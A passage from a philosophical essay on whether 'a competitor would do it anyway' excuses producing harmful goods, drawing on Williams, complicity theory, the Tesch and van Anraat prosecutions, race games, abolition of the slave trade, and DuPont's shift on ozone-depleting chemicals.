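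When replacement is likely but not certain, the expected-value argument is strong again, as it was for the product whose maker could save 145 lives in expectation by refusing. Venkatesh notes that a worse replacement could offset the expected benefit of refusing. If George refused, his place in the laboratory might go to a chemist with more dangerous ideas, so his excuse for accepting would become "better us than them".

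Nefsky's idea of helping does not clearly support criticism of a fully replaceable firm. If a regime is certain to get its tear gas from someone, one firm's refusal to sell will not leave it short. By her test the firm's sale looks superfluous, however deeply the firm is involved in what follows. Her account explains why people should join an effort that might fail, which is a different question from why they should leave one that will succeed without them.

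### Blame without making a difference

An agent might deserve blame for an act that did not make the outcome worse. In *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023), Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg argue that a person is blameworthy for an outcome when it is worse than some alternative and the person's failure to care enough caused it. In their example, Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window to upset them. If the shock kills the husband, they do not think she is automatically to blame for his death, because her fault has to match the outcome and she may have cared enough about whether he lived.

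Suppose a friend of Suzy's had a stone ready and would have thrown it if she had not, so the window would have broken anyway. The account still compares the broken window with a better possibility, an intact one, and does not require that the window would have stayed intact without Suzy. Her spite led to the damage through a real chain of events, while her friend's did not, because the friend threw nothing.

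Gunnemyr and Touborg add the condition that a cause must make the outcome more secure, which preserves a weaker link to counterfactuals. The window is closer to breaking when two children are ready to throw than when there is only one, who might miss. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), Gunnemyr uses the same idea to argue that people can have reason not to contribute to a harm that will happen whatever they do. They have such a reason if the harm occurs in some of the relevant possibilities but not others, and contributing brings it closer.

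A producer could object that if replacement is certain, the harm cannot be avoided. This would be a good objection if the rival were a machine that released the gas automatically. But a rival company consists of people who could also refuse, and it seems wrong to treat their refusal as impossible merely because everyone expects them to agree. Otherwise two companies could each rule out the other's refusal and both avoid blame.

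Under this approach, an agent's reasons for acting matter. A manager who never asked what the gas would be used for showed too little concern for the people it injured. Christensen's conditional exporter, who sells only after checking that refusal would protect nobody, is harder to blame, because he would have given up the sale if that had protected anyone. An unconditional exporter who mentions the competition only when criticised gets no such credit, even if his claim about it is true. Someone in Schindler's position, who takes over harmful work to obstruct it, need not lack concern at all.

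### What each theory must say about a replaceable producer

Suppose a company sells tear gas to a regime, a rival would have filled the same order on the same day at the same price, and refusing would have had no useful side effects. A strict consequentialist must accept that the sale made nothing worse, and so cannot call it wrong merely because people were hurt.

That helps the company less than it seems to, because the difference premise compares an act only with refraining, whereas strict consequentialism compares it with every available alternative and requires the best. On the strict view, if the company could have sold the gas and given the profit to the protesters' hospital, it was wrong to keep the money. But a strict consequentialist must also say that this was no more wrong than a baker's keeping the same amount when the hospital needed it just as much, and many people will think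 this misses what is objectionable about selling the gas.

He can add that the people who run the company may have bad characters, since Glover insists on judging acts separately from the people who perform them. He can also worry that others will misuse the argument, because few people estimate replacement rates carefully when they stand to make money. It might therefore be better if the argument were not widely known, and Glover accepts that a moral theory can consistently recommend some such secrecy. A company that announced the defence in public would then do harm by announcing it, even if the defence was correct.

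Budolfson points out that if waste makes a consumer's purchases harmless, factory farmers could make their customers innocent by wasting more animals. An arms company could similarly make itself replaceable by licensing its designs to a competitor. This is awkward for the consequentialist, who can condemn the licence because it removed the chance to prevent later harm, but has no objection to the company's sales once the competitor is ready.

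A non-consequentialist can object to the sales themselves. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that consumers' inefficacy is a problem for non-consequentialists too, because a shopper who makes no difference to a farm does not harm animals in the way that ordinary moral rules forbid. He does not extend this argument to the producers, who do the harming. In his earlier paper, he notes that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the others would have beaten him just as badly. On this view, a company that dumps poison in a river cannot excuse itself by saying that another company would have done so instead.

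Non-consequentialists face difficulties too. They must say that the company should give up the profit and the jobs even though this will not make a single protester safer. They also need a principled list of what is forbidden. Glover complained that a list of separate absolute bans, covering everything from chemical weapons research to forgetting to vote, would be very long and have no clear basis.

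That list is harder to draw up for suppliers, because a company's gas injures people only when a police officer fires it. Budolfson proposes that how strong the objection is depends on how essential harm is to the act. Farmers can raise chickens humanely, and a power station can burn coal without anyone intending the damage to the climate. But harm is essential to making electric-shock batons for a regime's interrogators, because the customer buys them to hurt prisoners.

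## Complicity and personal integrity

Someone can refuse to make electric-shock batons even if she does not believe that refusing will spare any prisoner. Her objection is that she would be the one making them. A strict consequentialist cannot give this objection any weight, but many people would act on it. Philosophers have tried to explain it in terms of her integrity and her complicity in what the customer does.

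### George and the weapons laboratory

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams attacks utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only people's well-being. One of his examples is George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and whose poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless and that, if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly.

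If George accepts, his family is better off and the research probably goes more slowly, so a utilitarian has to say he should take the job. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer.

He argues that utilitarians leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. They are committed instead to what he calls negative responsibility. On this view, if I know that a worse outcome will follow unless I act, and choose not to act, I am responsible for that outcome even if someone else's decision brings it about. George would therefore be responsible for his rival's discoveries as well as his own.

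Williams makes the same point about Jim, the traveller who can save nineteen villagers by killing one. Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The captain would be acting on his own plans, as would the chemist who wants George's job.

George's opposition to chemical weapons is also one of the commitments he has built his life around. A utilitarian would have him give it up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences. A utilitarian would also have him treat his revulsion as an unpleasant experience, like a headache, when he sees it as a sign that the work is wrong. Williams thinks that a person who learned to see his moral feelings this way would lose his integrity in the most literal sense.

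A utilitarian could try to justify George's refusal by counting side effects, as Glover does, but Williams is sceptical. He argues that if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, George's guilt about it is irrational by those standards, and a consistent utilitarian should ignore it. Williams imagines a harmless racial minority whose mere presence distresses a prejudiced majority. If all distress counts, the calculation may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian who avoids this result by excluding feelings that rest on mistaken moral views has to exclude George's guilt too. George's refusal is also unlikely to lead others to refuse, because he has no public role and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

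The appeal to integrity works better as an argument against utilitarianism than as an argument for refusing. A chemist who had devoted his life to poison gas would also violate a deep commitment if he switched to making dyes. Edward Teller was probably as committed to the hydrogen bomb as Joseph Rotblat was to leaving Los Alamos. Integrity can explain why it matters to George that he would be the one doing the research, but it can't explain what is wrong with the research.

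### The charge of self-indulgence

An obvious complaint is that George cares more about his own purity than about the people the weapons might kill. Glover called this attitude possessiveness about one's own virtue. Williams addressed this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, where he assumed it was beyond reasonable doubt that refusing would lead to the worse outcome.

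His answer is that self-indulgence is a matter of motive. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. A man may do something reckless out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can go wrong in the same way. A man who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general welfare may care mostly about his image as a benevolent person.

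On this account, integrity is not a motive, and Williams doubts that it is even a virtue. People with integrity act from the commitments that are most deeply their own, and they need not think about integrity while doing so. He says much the same of the thought that evil may come into the world, but "not through me". A person who says this is refusing without giving a reason. The reason might be fear of contamination or a kind of pride, but it could also be the damage mustard gas does to people's lungs.

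Williams also treats how much someone gives up as evidence of his sincerity. George would lose a lot, but so would his wife and children, and the children have had no say in the decision.

The answer shows that George's motive wasn't bad, if he really refused out of concern about the weapons. It doesn't show that he was right to refuse, because people can do the wrong thing for admirable reasons. Williams would resist separating motive from rightness so sharply. He argues that if we want the world to contain people with strong commitments, we cannot also want them to abandon those commitments whenever a calculation favours it. That is a good reason to want chemists like George, though a utilitarian can agree and still think George made a mistake in this case.

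### What makes someone an accomplice

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, and it requires contributing to that wrong while knowing enough about it. The knowledge requirement distinguishes a tear gas company that knows what the police intend from a lorry driver who delivers its canisters without knowing, which the NESS test could not do.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice's help has to make a difference, and Sluiter and Yau compare the two sides in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*. John Gardner argued that accomplices should be liable only if their help leads to more wrongdoing. He found it odd to expect someone to pay attention to things that "will come out no better whatever she does". His view is close to the difference premise applied to accomplices, and it would acquit a fully replaceable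 supplier.

Glover's torturer could make the same excuse, so a defender of Gardner's view must explain why the excuse works only for the people who equip him. The most likely explanation is that torture is wrong in itself, whereas selling a baton is wrong only because of what the buyer does with it. This difference is real but may not be enough, because the seller knows that his batons will be the ones that hurt people, and the supplier the buyer would otherwise have used has no part in that harm.

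Christopher Kutz takes the opposite view. In *Complicity* (2000), he proposes that people who intentionally participate in what a group does are accountable for the harm the group does together, regardless of how much difference their own part made. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one aircraft had stayed behind, but each crew knowingly played its part in the raid. Glover's principle of divisibility would assign each crew a fraction of the damage, whereas Kutz holds each accountable for the whole raid, and would do so even if a reserve crew had been waiting to replace it.

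In a later article, Kutz describes a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm during a burglary. The example would be clearer if the alarm were broken and the guard did not know it. His silence would then make no difference to the burglary, but he would still have taken the burglar's side.

Kutz's principle fits people who share a plan, such as a bomber crew or the physicists at Los Alamos, better than it fits a trader who sells chemicals to anyone with money. The trader may know what his customer will do but not care whether the customer succeeds, so it is doubtful that he participates in the killing in Kutz's sense.

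Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree that depends on factors including how bad the main wrong is, what the contributor knew, how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose and how essential his contribution was. Replaceability affects only how essential the contribution was. If another company would have supplied the ingredients for mustard gas, that doesn't make the gas less cruel or change what the trader knew or how far he shared the buyer's purpose.

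How much this helps a replaceable supplier depends on how the four factors combine. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1, and give the supplier 0 for how essential he was and 1 for the other three. His complicity is zero if we multiply the scores, which is roughly Gardner's verdict, and 0.75 if we average them. Nobody can measure guilt this precisely, but someone who thinks replaceability removes all blame is in effect multiplying the factors.

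The meaning of "essential" also matters. Iraq's chemists may have needed a certain ingredient without needing it from a particular trader. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew this distinction, perhaps unintentionally, in its 1997 *Tadić* judgment. As Sluiter and Yau report, it counted help as substantial if the crime would probably not have happened in the same way "had not someone acted in the role" the accused took on. Under this test, the court imagines the role empty, so the availability of a replacement is no defence. A supplier could object that someone else would in fact have filled the role, but a court that accepted this objection would be asking whether the accused was irreplaceable, when the question was whether the help mattered.

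### Bruno Tesch

Bruno Tesch helped develop Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, long before the SS used it to murder people in gas chambers. He later ran a firm that supplied the camps, and he kept selling after he learned about the gassings. Contakes and Jashinsky blame him for continuing to sell, but not for helping to develop the pesticide, because nobody could have foreseen that use.

A British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch and two of his staff in 1946. His firm distributed Zyklon B but did not manufacture it, so a defence lawyer could plausibly argue that the SS would have obtained the gas anyway. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's 1947 report of the trial records that the court's legal adviser put three questions to the judges: whether the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, whether Tesch's firm had supplied it, and whether the accused knew what it was for.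 None of these was about other suppliers. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death, so the judges evidently did not think the argument was a defence. British military courts did not give reasoned judgments, so nobody can say whether they rejected it or ignored it.

The third defendant, a technician called Joachim Drosihn, was acquitted. The legal adviser had told the court that Drosihn's knowledge could not make him guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. This test resembles the difference premise, but the court seems to have considered each man's power over the firm's sales rather than over the final death toll. Tesch could have stopped his own firm from supplying the SS, but he too may have been unable to prevent the murders if the SS could have turned to another distributor.

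### Frans van Anraat

The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol, which is used in the textile industry and to make mustard gas, in the United States and Japan and sold it to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Iraq dropped mustard gas on towns in Iran and on its own Kurdish population. Van Anraat later claimed that he had expected Iraq to use the chemical for textiles, but judges replied that he had concealed where it was going and that an expert had found no Iraqi factory equipped to make printing ink or textile dye.

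In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that the attacks were meant to destroy the Kurds. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* quotes the presiding judge, Roel van Rossum, who said that van Anraat could not argue "that this would have happened even without his contribution". The judge directly rejected the replaceability defence, though the quoted remark does not explain why.

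The appeal court gave a fuller explanation in 2007, when it raised the sentence to 17 years. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the court held that under Dutch law an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, and that it is enough if the help promoted the crime or made it easier. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but reduced the sentence by six months.

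Van Anraat would have had a weak case even if the law had allowed the defence. According to the appeal court's findings, reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he provided at least 38% of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988. That share understates his importance, because the other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, many of them under international pressure. He then delivered at least 1,116 tons more, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely for new supplies. Another trader might have bought from the same American and Japanese sources, so the replacement rate was not necessarily zero. But van Anraat was himself the "someone else" who kept Iraq supplied after the others stopped. Their withdrawal should also have warned him about what he was selling, which makes his ignorance harder to believe.

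Victims of the attacks then sued van Anraat, and the district court awarded sixteen of them €25,000 each (Rechtbank 's-Gravenhage, 2013). He argued that the regime's decision to bomb civilians was so much worse than his sales that it broke the causal link between those sales and the injuries. The court replied that his sales were an indispensable link in the chain. On appeal he pointed out that other companies had supplied thiodiglycol too. The appeal court conceded that another supplier's chemical might in theory have caused the injuries, but found this very unlikely, because Iraq would hardly have bought so much from van Anraat if it still had plenty left (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2015). This dispute was about whose chemical was in the bombs, and it leaves open what another supplier would have done if van Anraat had refused to sell.

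Tesch was probably easier to replace, so his case is the better test of the defence, but van Anraat's contains the clearer ruling. Both courts convicted men who wanted money and were not proved to share their customers' aims. The Dutch appeal court assumed that van Anraat had acted only for profit. He might have been harder to convict at the International Criminal Court, whose statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

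Courts also have their own reason to disregard replaceability, which is deterrence. The Dutch judges wanted the sentence to warn other traders. If traders could escape punishment by showing that someone else was ready to sell, the law would deter none of them, and there would always be someone else ready to sell.

However, a rule that ignores how much difference a person made can go too far. In 2017 a Dutch court sentenced the timber trader Guus Kouwenhoven to 19 years for helping the Liberian president Charles Taylor's forces commit war crimes, partly by delivering weapons. Sluiter and Yau object that the judges never asked what share of Taylor's weapons came from Kouwenhoven, or whether the soldiers used them for crimes or only for lawful fighting. They accept that this may be impossible to prove in a chaotic war with many suppliers. In such cases they would convict a supplier whose help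 could have made a difference, even if nobody can show that it did. They would also consider whether the help had likely lawful uses, whether it went directly to the criminals and how it compared with what others provided. Under this test, a bank that lent money to the arms dealer might escape liability.

### Can a company have integrity?

Tesch and van Anraat were individuals who controlled their own businesses. In a large company the decision may not match the view of anyone in particular. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss problems of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree that their company should refuse an order for tear gas only if the police will misuse the gas and refusing would protect somebody. They vote as follows:

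| | Will the police misuse it? | Would refusing protect anyone? | Should we refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on the order, the company sells the gas, even though each reason for refusing has majority support. If they vote on the reasons and follow the result, the company refuses, even though two of the three directors wanted to sell. List and Pettit argue that an organisation can therefore have judgments of its own and be responsible for acting on them. The directors remain responsible for their votes and for the procedure they chose.

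It is less clear that a company can have integrity in Williams's sense. It can adopt principles and keep to them for decades as its staff come and go, even when this hurts its business. But it has no feelings to live with, and new owners can quickly replace its principles. It also has a commercial interest in looking virtuous. The firms that gave up napalm because of bad publicity were protecting their image. That motive is close to the one Williams calls self-indulgent in a person, though in a business it is merely prudent. At best, a company has integrity in the thin sense of keeping its commitments. Complicity is easier to apply to companies, because a company can plainly contribute to a wrong and its files often show what it knew.

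Directors might say that integrity is a luxury for people who act only for themselves. Williams sees some force in this for politicians, whose supporters expect results that may require ugly acts, and he treats their position as a separate problem. A director also owes something to shareholders and staff, and it is easier to sacrifice one's own income for a principle than to sacrifice theirs. But shareholders cannot authorise her to do something on their behalf that would be wrong for them to do themselves, such as selling gas to a brutal police force. Williams considers it bad faith to suppose that a role can settle all of a person's responsibilities.

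### Employees of a replaceable firm

An employee can claim to be replaceable twice over, since the firm could replace her and a rival could replace the firm. If w is the share of her work that a new recruit would do and r is the firm's replacement rate, her contribution to a harm H adds

(1 − w) × (1 − r) × H.

If both rates are 0.9, she adds only 1% of the harm her work appears to do. Someone who accepted the difference premise would find almost nothing to criticise in her taking the job.

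Complicity gives a less comfortable answer, because neither rate affects what she knows or intends. A designer who makes a shock baton more effective on prisoners is deeply involved in the torture, even if many other designers applied for the post, while a cook in the same company's canteen is barely involved, even if good cooks are hard to find. Most jobs fall between the two, and Drosihn's acquittal suggests that authority also matters. A director can stop a sale, but a technician may only be able to protest, ask for other work or leave.

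An employee also cannot use her firm's excuse to justify her own conduct. If the firm has established that a rival would fill any order it refused, its sales add less harm, but she still has to decide whether to take part in them. She can act with integrity even if her firm does not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a version of this decision before he joined the AI company Anthropic.

### What clean hands do for the victims

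The strongest objection to these arguments is that victims gain nothing when one person refuses to take part and someone else does the same harm. A woman blinded by tear gas is just as blind if the canister came from a less scrupulous country. She may even be harmed because a scrupulous supplier withdrew and a worse one took its place. Williams acknowledges that, if Jim refused, the villagers' relatives could truthfully say to him, "You could have prevented it".

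In the plain case of replacement, the objection applies to selling as well as to refusing. If a rival would sell the same gas on the same day, the victims gain nothing from the first seller's sale either. The sale benefits its shareholders and staff. The company is then choosing between taking part in an injury and giving up some money, and it cannot present its profit as a sacrifice made for the people it injures. Jim's position is different because nineteen villagers will live if he accepts. Williams himself allowed that Jim perhaps ought to shoot, though he denied that this was obvious.

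Complicity can also be justified. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers largely controlled, and so helped to feed the killers. Lepora and Goodin think that people in this position may be right to stay if they recognise that they are contributing to a wrong and if the good they do outweighs it. A supplier could make the same case if it protected people, but it would have to show what it had achieved for them, and it would not be enough to say that a competitor would have supplied the goods anyway.

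One rough test is to ask what the victims would want. In Williams's story, the villagers beg Jim to accept. Protesters in Hong Kong would probably not beg Britain to sell the tear gas before the United States could. George's case is harder, because the people his laboratory's weapons might kill could reasonably prefer him to his rival. But they would have little reason to be glad he was there if he did the job well, so taking it for their sake would mean doing it badly on purpose, which is the compromise Glover warned against.

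## Collective action and the duty to seek agreement

A company that stops selling tear gas while its rivals continue may avoid complicity without protecting any protesters. If all the sellers stopped, the police would eventually run out. The options premise, that a company can only do the work or stand aside, omits the possibility of a joint stop. How realistic a joint stop is depends partly on what the companies want, and two companies racing each other may want quite different things.

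### Two kinds of race

Suppose firms A and B make the same dangerous product. Each can restrain itself or race, which means selling as much as it can as fast as it can. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and higher is better. The payoffs don't include the harm to the public, which is lowest when both firms restrain themselves.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
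|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A therefore gets one unit more by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

The second table is an assurance game:

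| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B holds back with probability p, A's expected value is 1 + 3p from holding back and 2 + p from racing, so A should hold back whenever p is more than a half. Grace's game about two sides that might build a dangerous machine has the same structure, so each side's fear of the other could be self-fulfilling.

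An outsider who sees two firms racing cannot tell which table describes them, but the remedies differ. In the assurance game, good evidence that B will hold back is enough to make A hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain of B's restraint, so the payoffs have to change. Suppose a government imposes a fine of two units on every firm that races. Racing alone then yields 2 instead of 4, racing together yields 0, and both firms hold back. Both should welcome the fine, because they end up with 3 each instead of 2 and never have to pay it.

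### What the plea commits a firm to

A firm that says "a competitor will" is giving its rivals' behaviour as its reason for going ahead. If that is the real reason, the firm would stop if its rivals did. It should therefore be willing to say so publicly, naming the product it would give up and the rivals that would have to give it up too. A sincere firm risks little by making this conditional commitment, because it would have to stop only if those rivals did too.

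The firm should also want a rule that binds everybody. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would keep racing if its rival stopped voluntarily, it prefers joint restraint (3) to a joint race (2). A firm has reason to oppose every such rule only if it prefers the race, perhaps because it expects to win or because restraint would destroy its market. That firm can't blame its competitors for its decision to race, since it would rather race them than have everyone stop.

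A firm's lobbying is therefore good evidence of what it wants. If the firm cites competition in its speeches to defend its conduct while its trade association fights the law that would end that competition, then competition is probably not its real reason. The firm can fairly oppose a bad draft of the law, such as one that exempts its largest rival, but it should then propose a better one.

The duty rests on outcomes as well as consistency, because seeking a rule may do more good than either carrying on quietly or leaving. Suppose a pesticide maker could run a campaign that raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and the ban would prevent 2,000 poisonings a year. The campaign would prevent an expected 20 poisonings a year. If other firms would fully replace the company's output, withdrawing alone would prevent none. The higher the replacement rate, the more an agreement achieves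 compared with a lone refusal, so replaceability is a reason to seek agreement.

How much a firm must do depends on its position. As the only maker of napalm, Dow could get an answer from the defence secretary that a small supplier could not have got. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, so they may have to go through a government. This legal barrier is a reason to ask for legislation, though firms sometimes present it as a reason to do nothing.

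### From "what if everyone did that?" to cooperation

Glover and Lyons showed that asking "what if everyone did that?" gives a replaceable scientist no reason to refuse alone. The question is more useful when addressed to all the scientists at once. The research would stop if they all refused, which is a reason to propose that they do.

The legal philosopher Donald Regan built a moral theory on this idea in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). He noticed that each member of a group can do what is best given what the others do, and the group can still produce a bad result. Under his remedy, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should be ready to cooperate, find out who else is ready, and then do their part in the best plan for those people, given how everyone else will behave. If nobody else is ready, a person should do whatever is best in the circumstances, which may include taking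 part in the hazardous conduct. But the theory requires looking for partners first, so a person who never looked cannot use a lack of partners as a defence.

Felix Pinkert made the problem harder in 2015 with a case that Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) set out and criticise in *The Difference We Make*. Ann and Ben each manage a factory. The world does best if both produce cleanly, second best if both pollute, and worst if only one does. Each will pollute whatever the other does, and each knows this. Because Ben will pollute regardless, Ann does the most good by polluting too, and the same is true of Ben. Consequentialism seems unable to fault either of them, although together they produce a worse result than they could have.

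Pinkert answers that people must do the best act and must also be such that they would have done the best act if others had behaved differently. Ann fails this test because she would have polluted even if Ben had been willing to produce cleanly. A company that says "a competitor will" but would have sold the product anyway fails for the same reason, as does Christensen's unconditional exporter.

Forcehimes and Semrau object that the two demands can conflict. Someone in Jim's position may have to kill one person to save nineteen, and the killing may harden him so much that he acts badly in later situations. He would then fail the demand on his character by killing, or the demand on his act by refusing. Time and money spent preparing for every conceivable situation also can't be used for the actual one. This is a good objection to requiring readiness for all possible behaviour by others. A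 more modest requirement, to be ready for the cooperation that might realistically be on offer, would demand much less of a company, and Ann would still fail it if Ben could ever have changed his mind.

Forcehimes and Semrau also object that the story omits how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. Suppose Ann has a paralysing phobia of ketchup and arranges for someone to smear it on the button that would stop her factory polluting. She can no longer press the button, but she is to blame for that. If neither manager did anything like this, each could excuse their own stubbornness only by pointing to the other's, which Forcehimes and Semrau call circular. It is circular, but such a situation may still occur. In the assurance game, two firms may each be racing only because the other is, without either having started it. The firms would then have an excellent reason to talk to each other.

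Free-riding does not explain what is wrong in such cases. Budolfson points out that people free-ride on a successful joint effort, and here there is none. He thinks that new political action is usually missing, rather than a few more individuals refusing to take part.

### Pitt and the slave trade

British politicians argued about replaceability for years before they abolished their country's slave trade. In April 1792 the prime minister, William Pitt, answered members of Parliament who said that they too favoured abolition, but that Britain should wait because "the French will not abolish" and neither would the Dutch.

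He first argued that before continuing to inflict an evil because others would inflict it anyway, Britain should be "extremely sure indeed" that they would. He then gave reasons to doubt it. The colony of Saint-Domingue, which had taken three-quarters of the slaves that France's colonies needed, was in revolt. British ships also carried slaves for the other European powers. To replace them, those powers would have to take up to £2 million out of other trades to buy 30,000 or 40,000 people a year.

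Pitt also argued that other countries could make the same argument about Britain with much more justice, because it was more involved in the trade than any of them and had spent years investigating it. If Parliament allowed the trade to continue after that investigation, they would conclude that nothing was wrong with it. If every nation waited for all the others, the trade would never end. He wanted Britain to stop even if nobody followed, and to do its utmost to persuade others to stop as well.

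The House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 for gradual abolition of the slave trade, but the trade continued. Denmark decided the same year to end its own slave trade, partly because it expected Britain and France to do so soon and then press smaller countries to follow. The forecast was premature, but it shows that expectations about what other countries will do can encourage restraint as well as racing. In June 1806, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, complained that Britain had still not taken a single step towards abolition and had let other nations take the lead.

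Two weeks later Lord Hawkesbury gave the House of Lords the replaceability defence in full. Hansard's *HL Deb 24 June 1806 vol 7 cc802-9* reports him as doubting that "one slave less would be imported" if Britain withdrew. He added the "better us than them" argument that the trade would pass to countries without Britain's rules on conditions aboard slave ships. The Lords supported abolition by 41 votes to 20, and agreed without a vote to ask the king to consult other powers. Hansard's *HL Deb 12 January 1807 vol 8 c432* records that Hawkesbury asked the following January what the government had done about that request, a fair question that also suited him as an opponent of the abolition bill.

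Parliament passed the bill abolishing the slave trade in 1807 without waiting for other countries. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, show that Pitt had been too hopeful. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and traders from other countries took over much of that trade. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade.

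Hawkesbury seems to have been wrong too. The colonies, the United States and Brazil had imported 771,000 slaves in the 1790s, so the trade fell by about a third. The fall does not show how much of Britain's trade others took over, because an American ban on imports and the British navy also reduced the trade, while growing demand for sugar increased it. But such a fall is hard to reconcile with his prediction that Britain's withdrawal would make no difference.

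Britain had abolished its own slave trade without waiting for other countries to agree, and it then had to seek their agreement. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes how three-quarters of a million people, out of a population of twelve million, signed petitions in the summer of 1814 because a peace treaty with France did not ban the trade immediately. The European powers condemned the trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 but set no date for ending it and no means of enforcement. In 1817, with Hawkesbury (by then Lord Liverpool) as prime minister, Britain used threats, cash and moral persuasion to get better treaties with Spain and Portugal. These let each side's navy search the other's ships, and set up international courts to judge the cases.

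The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, but slave traders could escape them by flying the French or American flag. The United States did not sign a treaty letting the British navy search ships under its flag until 1862, and the trade ended five years later. Martinez gives much of the credit to the treaties and to changing attitudes, while Kaufmann and Pape emphasise British coercion of Brazil and Cuba. These causes were hard to separate. After Britain seized slave ships in Brazilian waters in 1850, a Brazilian politician argued for abolition on the ground that his country was the only one still outside the treaty system.

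Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade lost it about 5,000 lives, and 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols made up only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest came from lost trade, higher sugar prices and compensation to slave owners, so seeking agreement cost little compared with acting before other countries did. Some MPs still tried to end the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who find that MPs voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

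Few companies could copy this, since Britain had the strongest navy in the world. Britain had also paid heavily to show it was sincere, yet many French and American observers still suspected that the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. American regulators soon began to phase out CFCs in spray cans, but most other countries did less. According to Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs. The chemical company, which later took over PFOA production from 3M, opposed further rules for about a decade, arguing that governments should wait for more research.

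In September 1986 DuPont changed its position. In a statement, it still denied that CFCs posed any immediate hazard, but said that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent and that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It supported an international agreement under the United Nations. The following year, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study, the company told Congress that there was no immediate crisis requiring "unilateral regulation".

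A firm worried about replacement has reason to say this, but so does a firm that wants to avoid a national law and expects international talks to fail. In DuPont's case the talks succeeded, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, finds that the chemical industry first opposed a binding agreement and then helped to make it a success.

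DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. It had reported in 1980 that substitutes existed for some uses of CFCs, but a company selling a more expensive substitute would have lost customers to rivals that still sold CFCs. A rule binding everyone would create a market for the new chemicals. DuPont's position therefore probably resembled the assurance game, in which joint restraint is best for the firm as well as for the public. Maxwell (1997) argues that the company's economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation all helped to shape the international rules. The threat of domestic regulation mattered because, without a worldwide limit, American producers might have been the only ones restricted.

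These motives do not count against the company's plea, since a firm that says it would stop if others did need not be selfless. DuPont's conduct before 1986 is more damaging. Greenpeace says that DuPont suspended its research on substitutes once Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure. In 1986 the company estimated that substitutes would take about five years to introduce. If Greenpeace is right, DuPont had caused some of that delay itself, much as Ann did with the ketchup.

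The protocol also dealt with replacement. It would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to go first. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave producers less reason to move to them.

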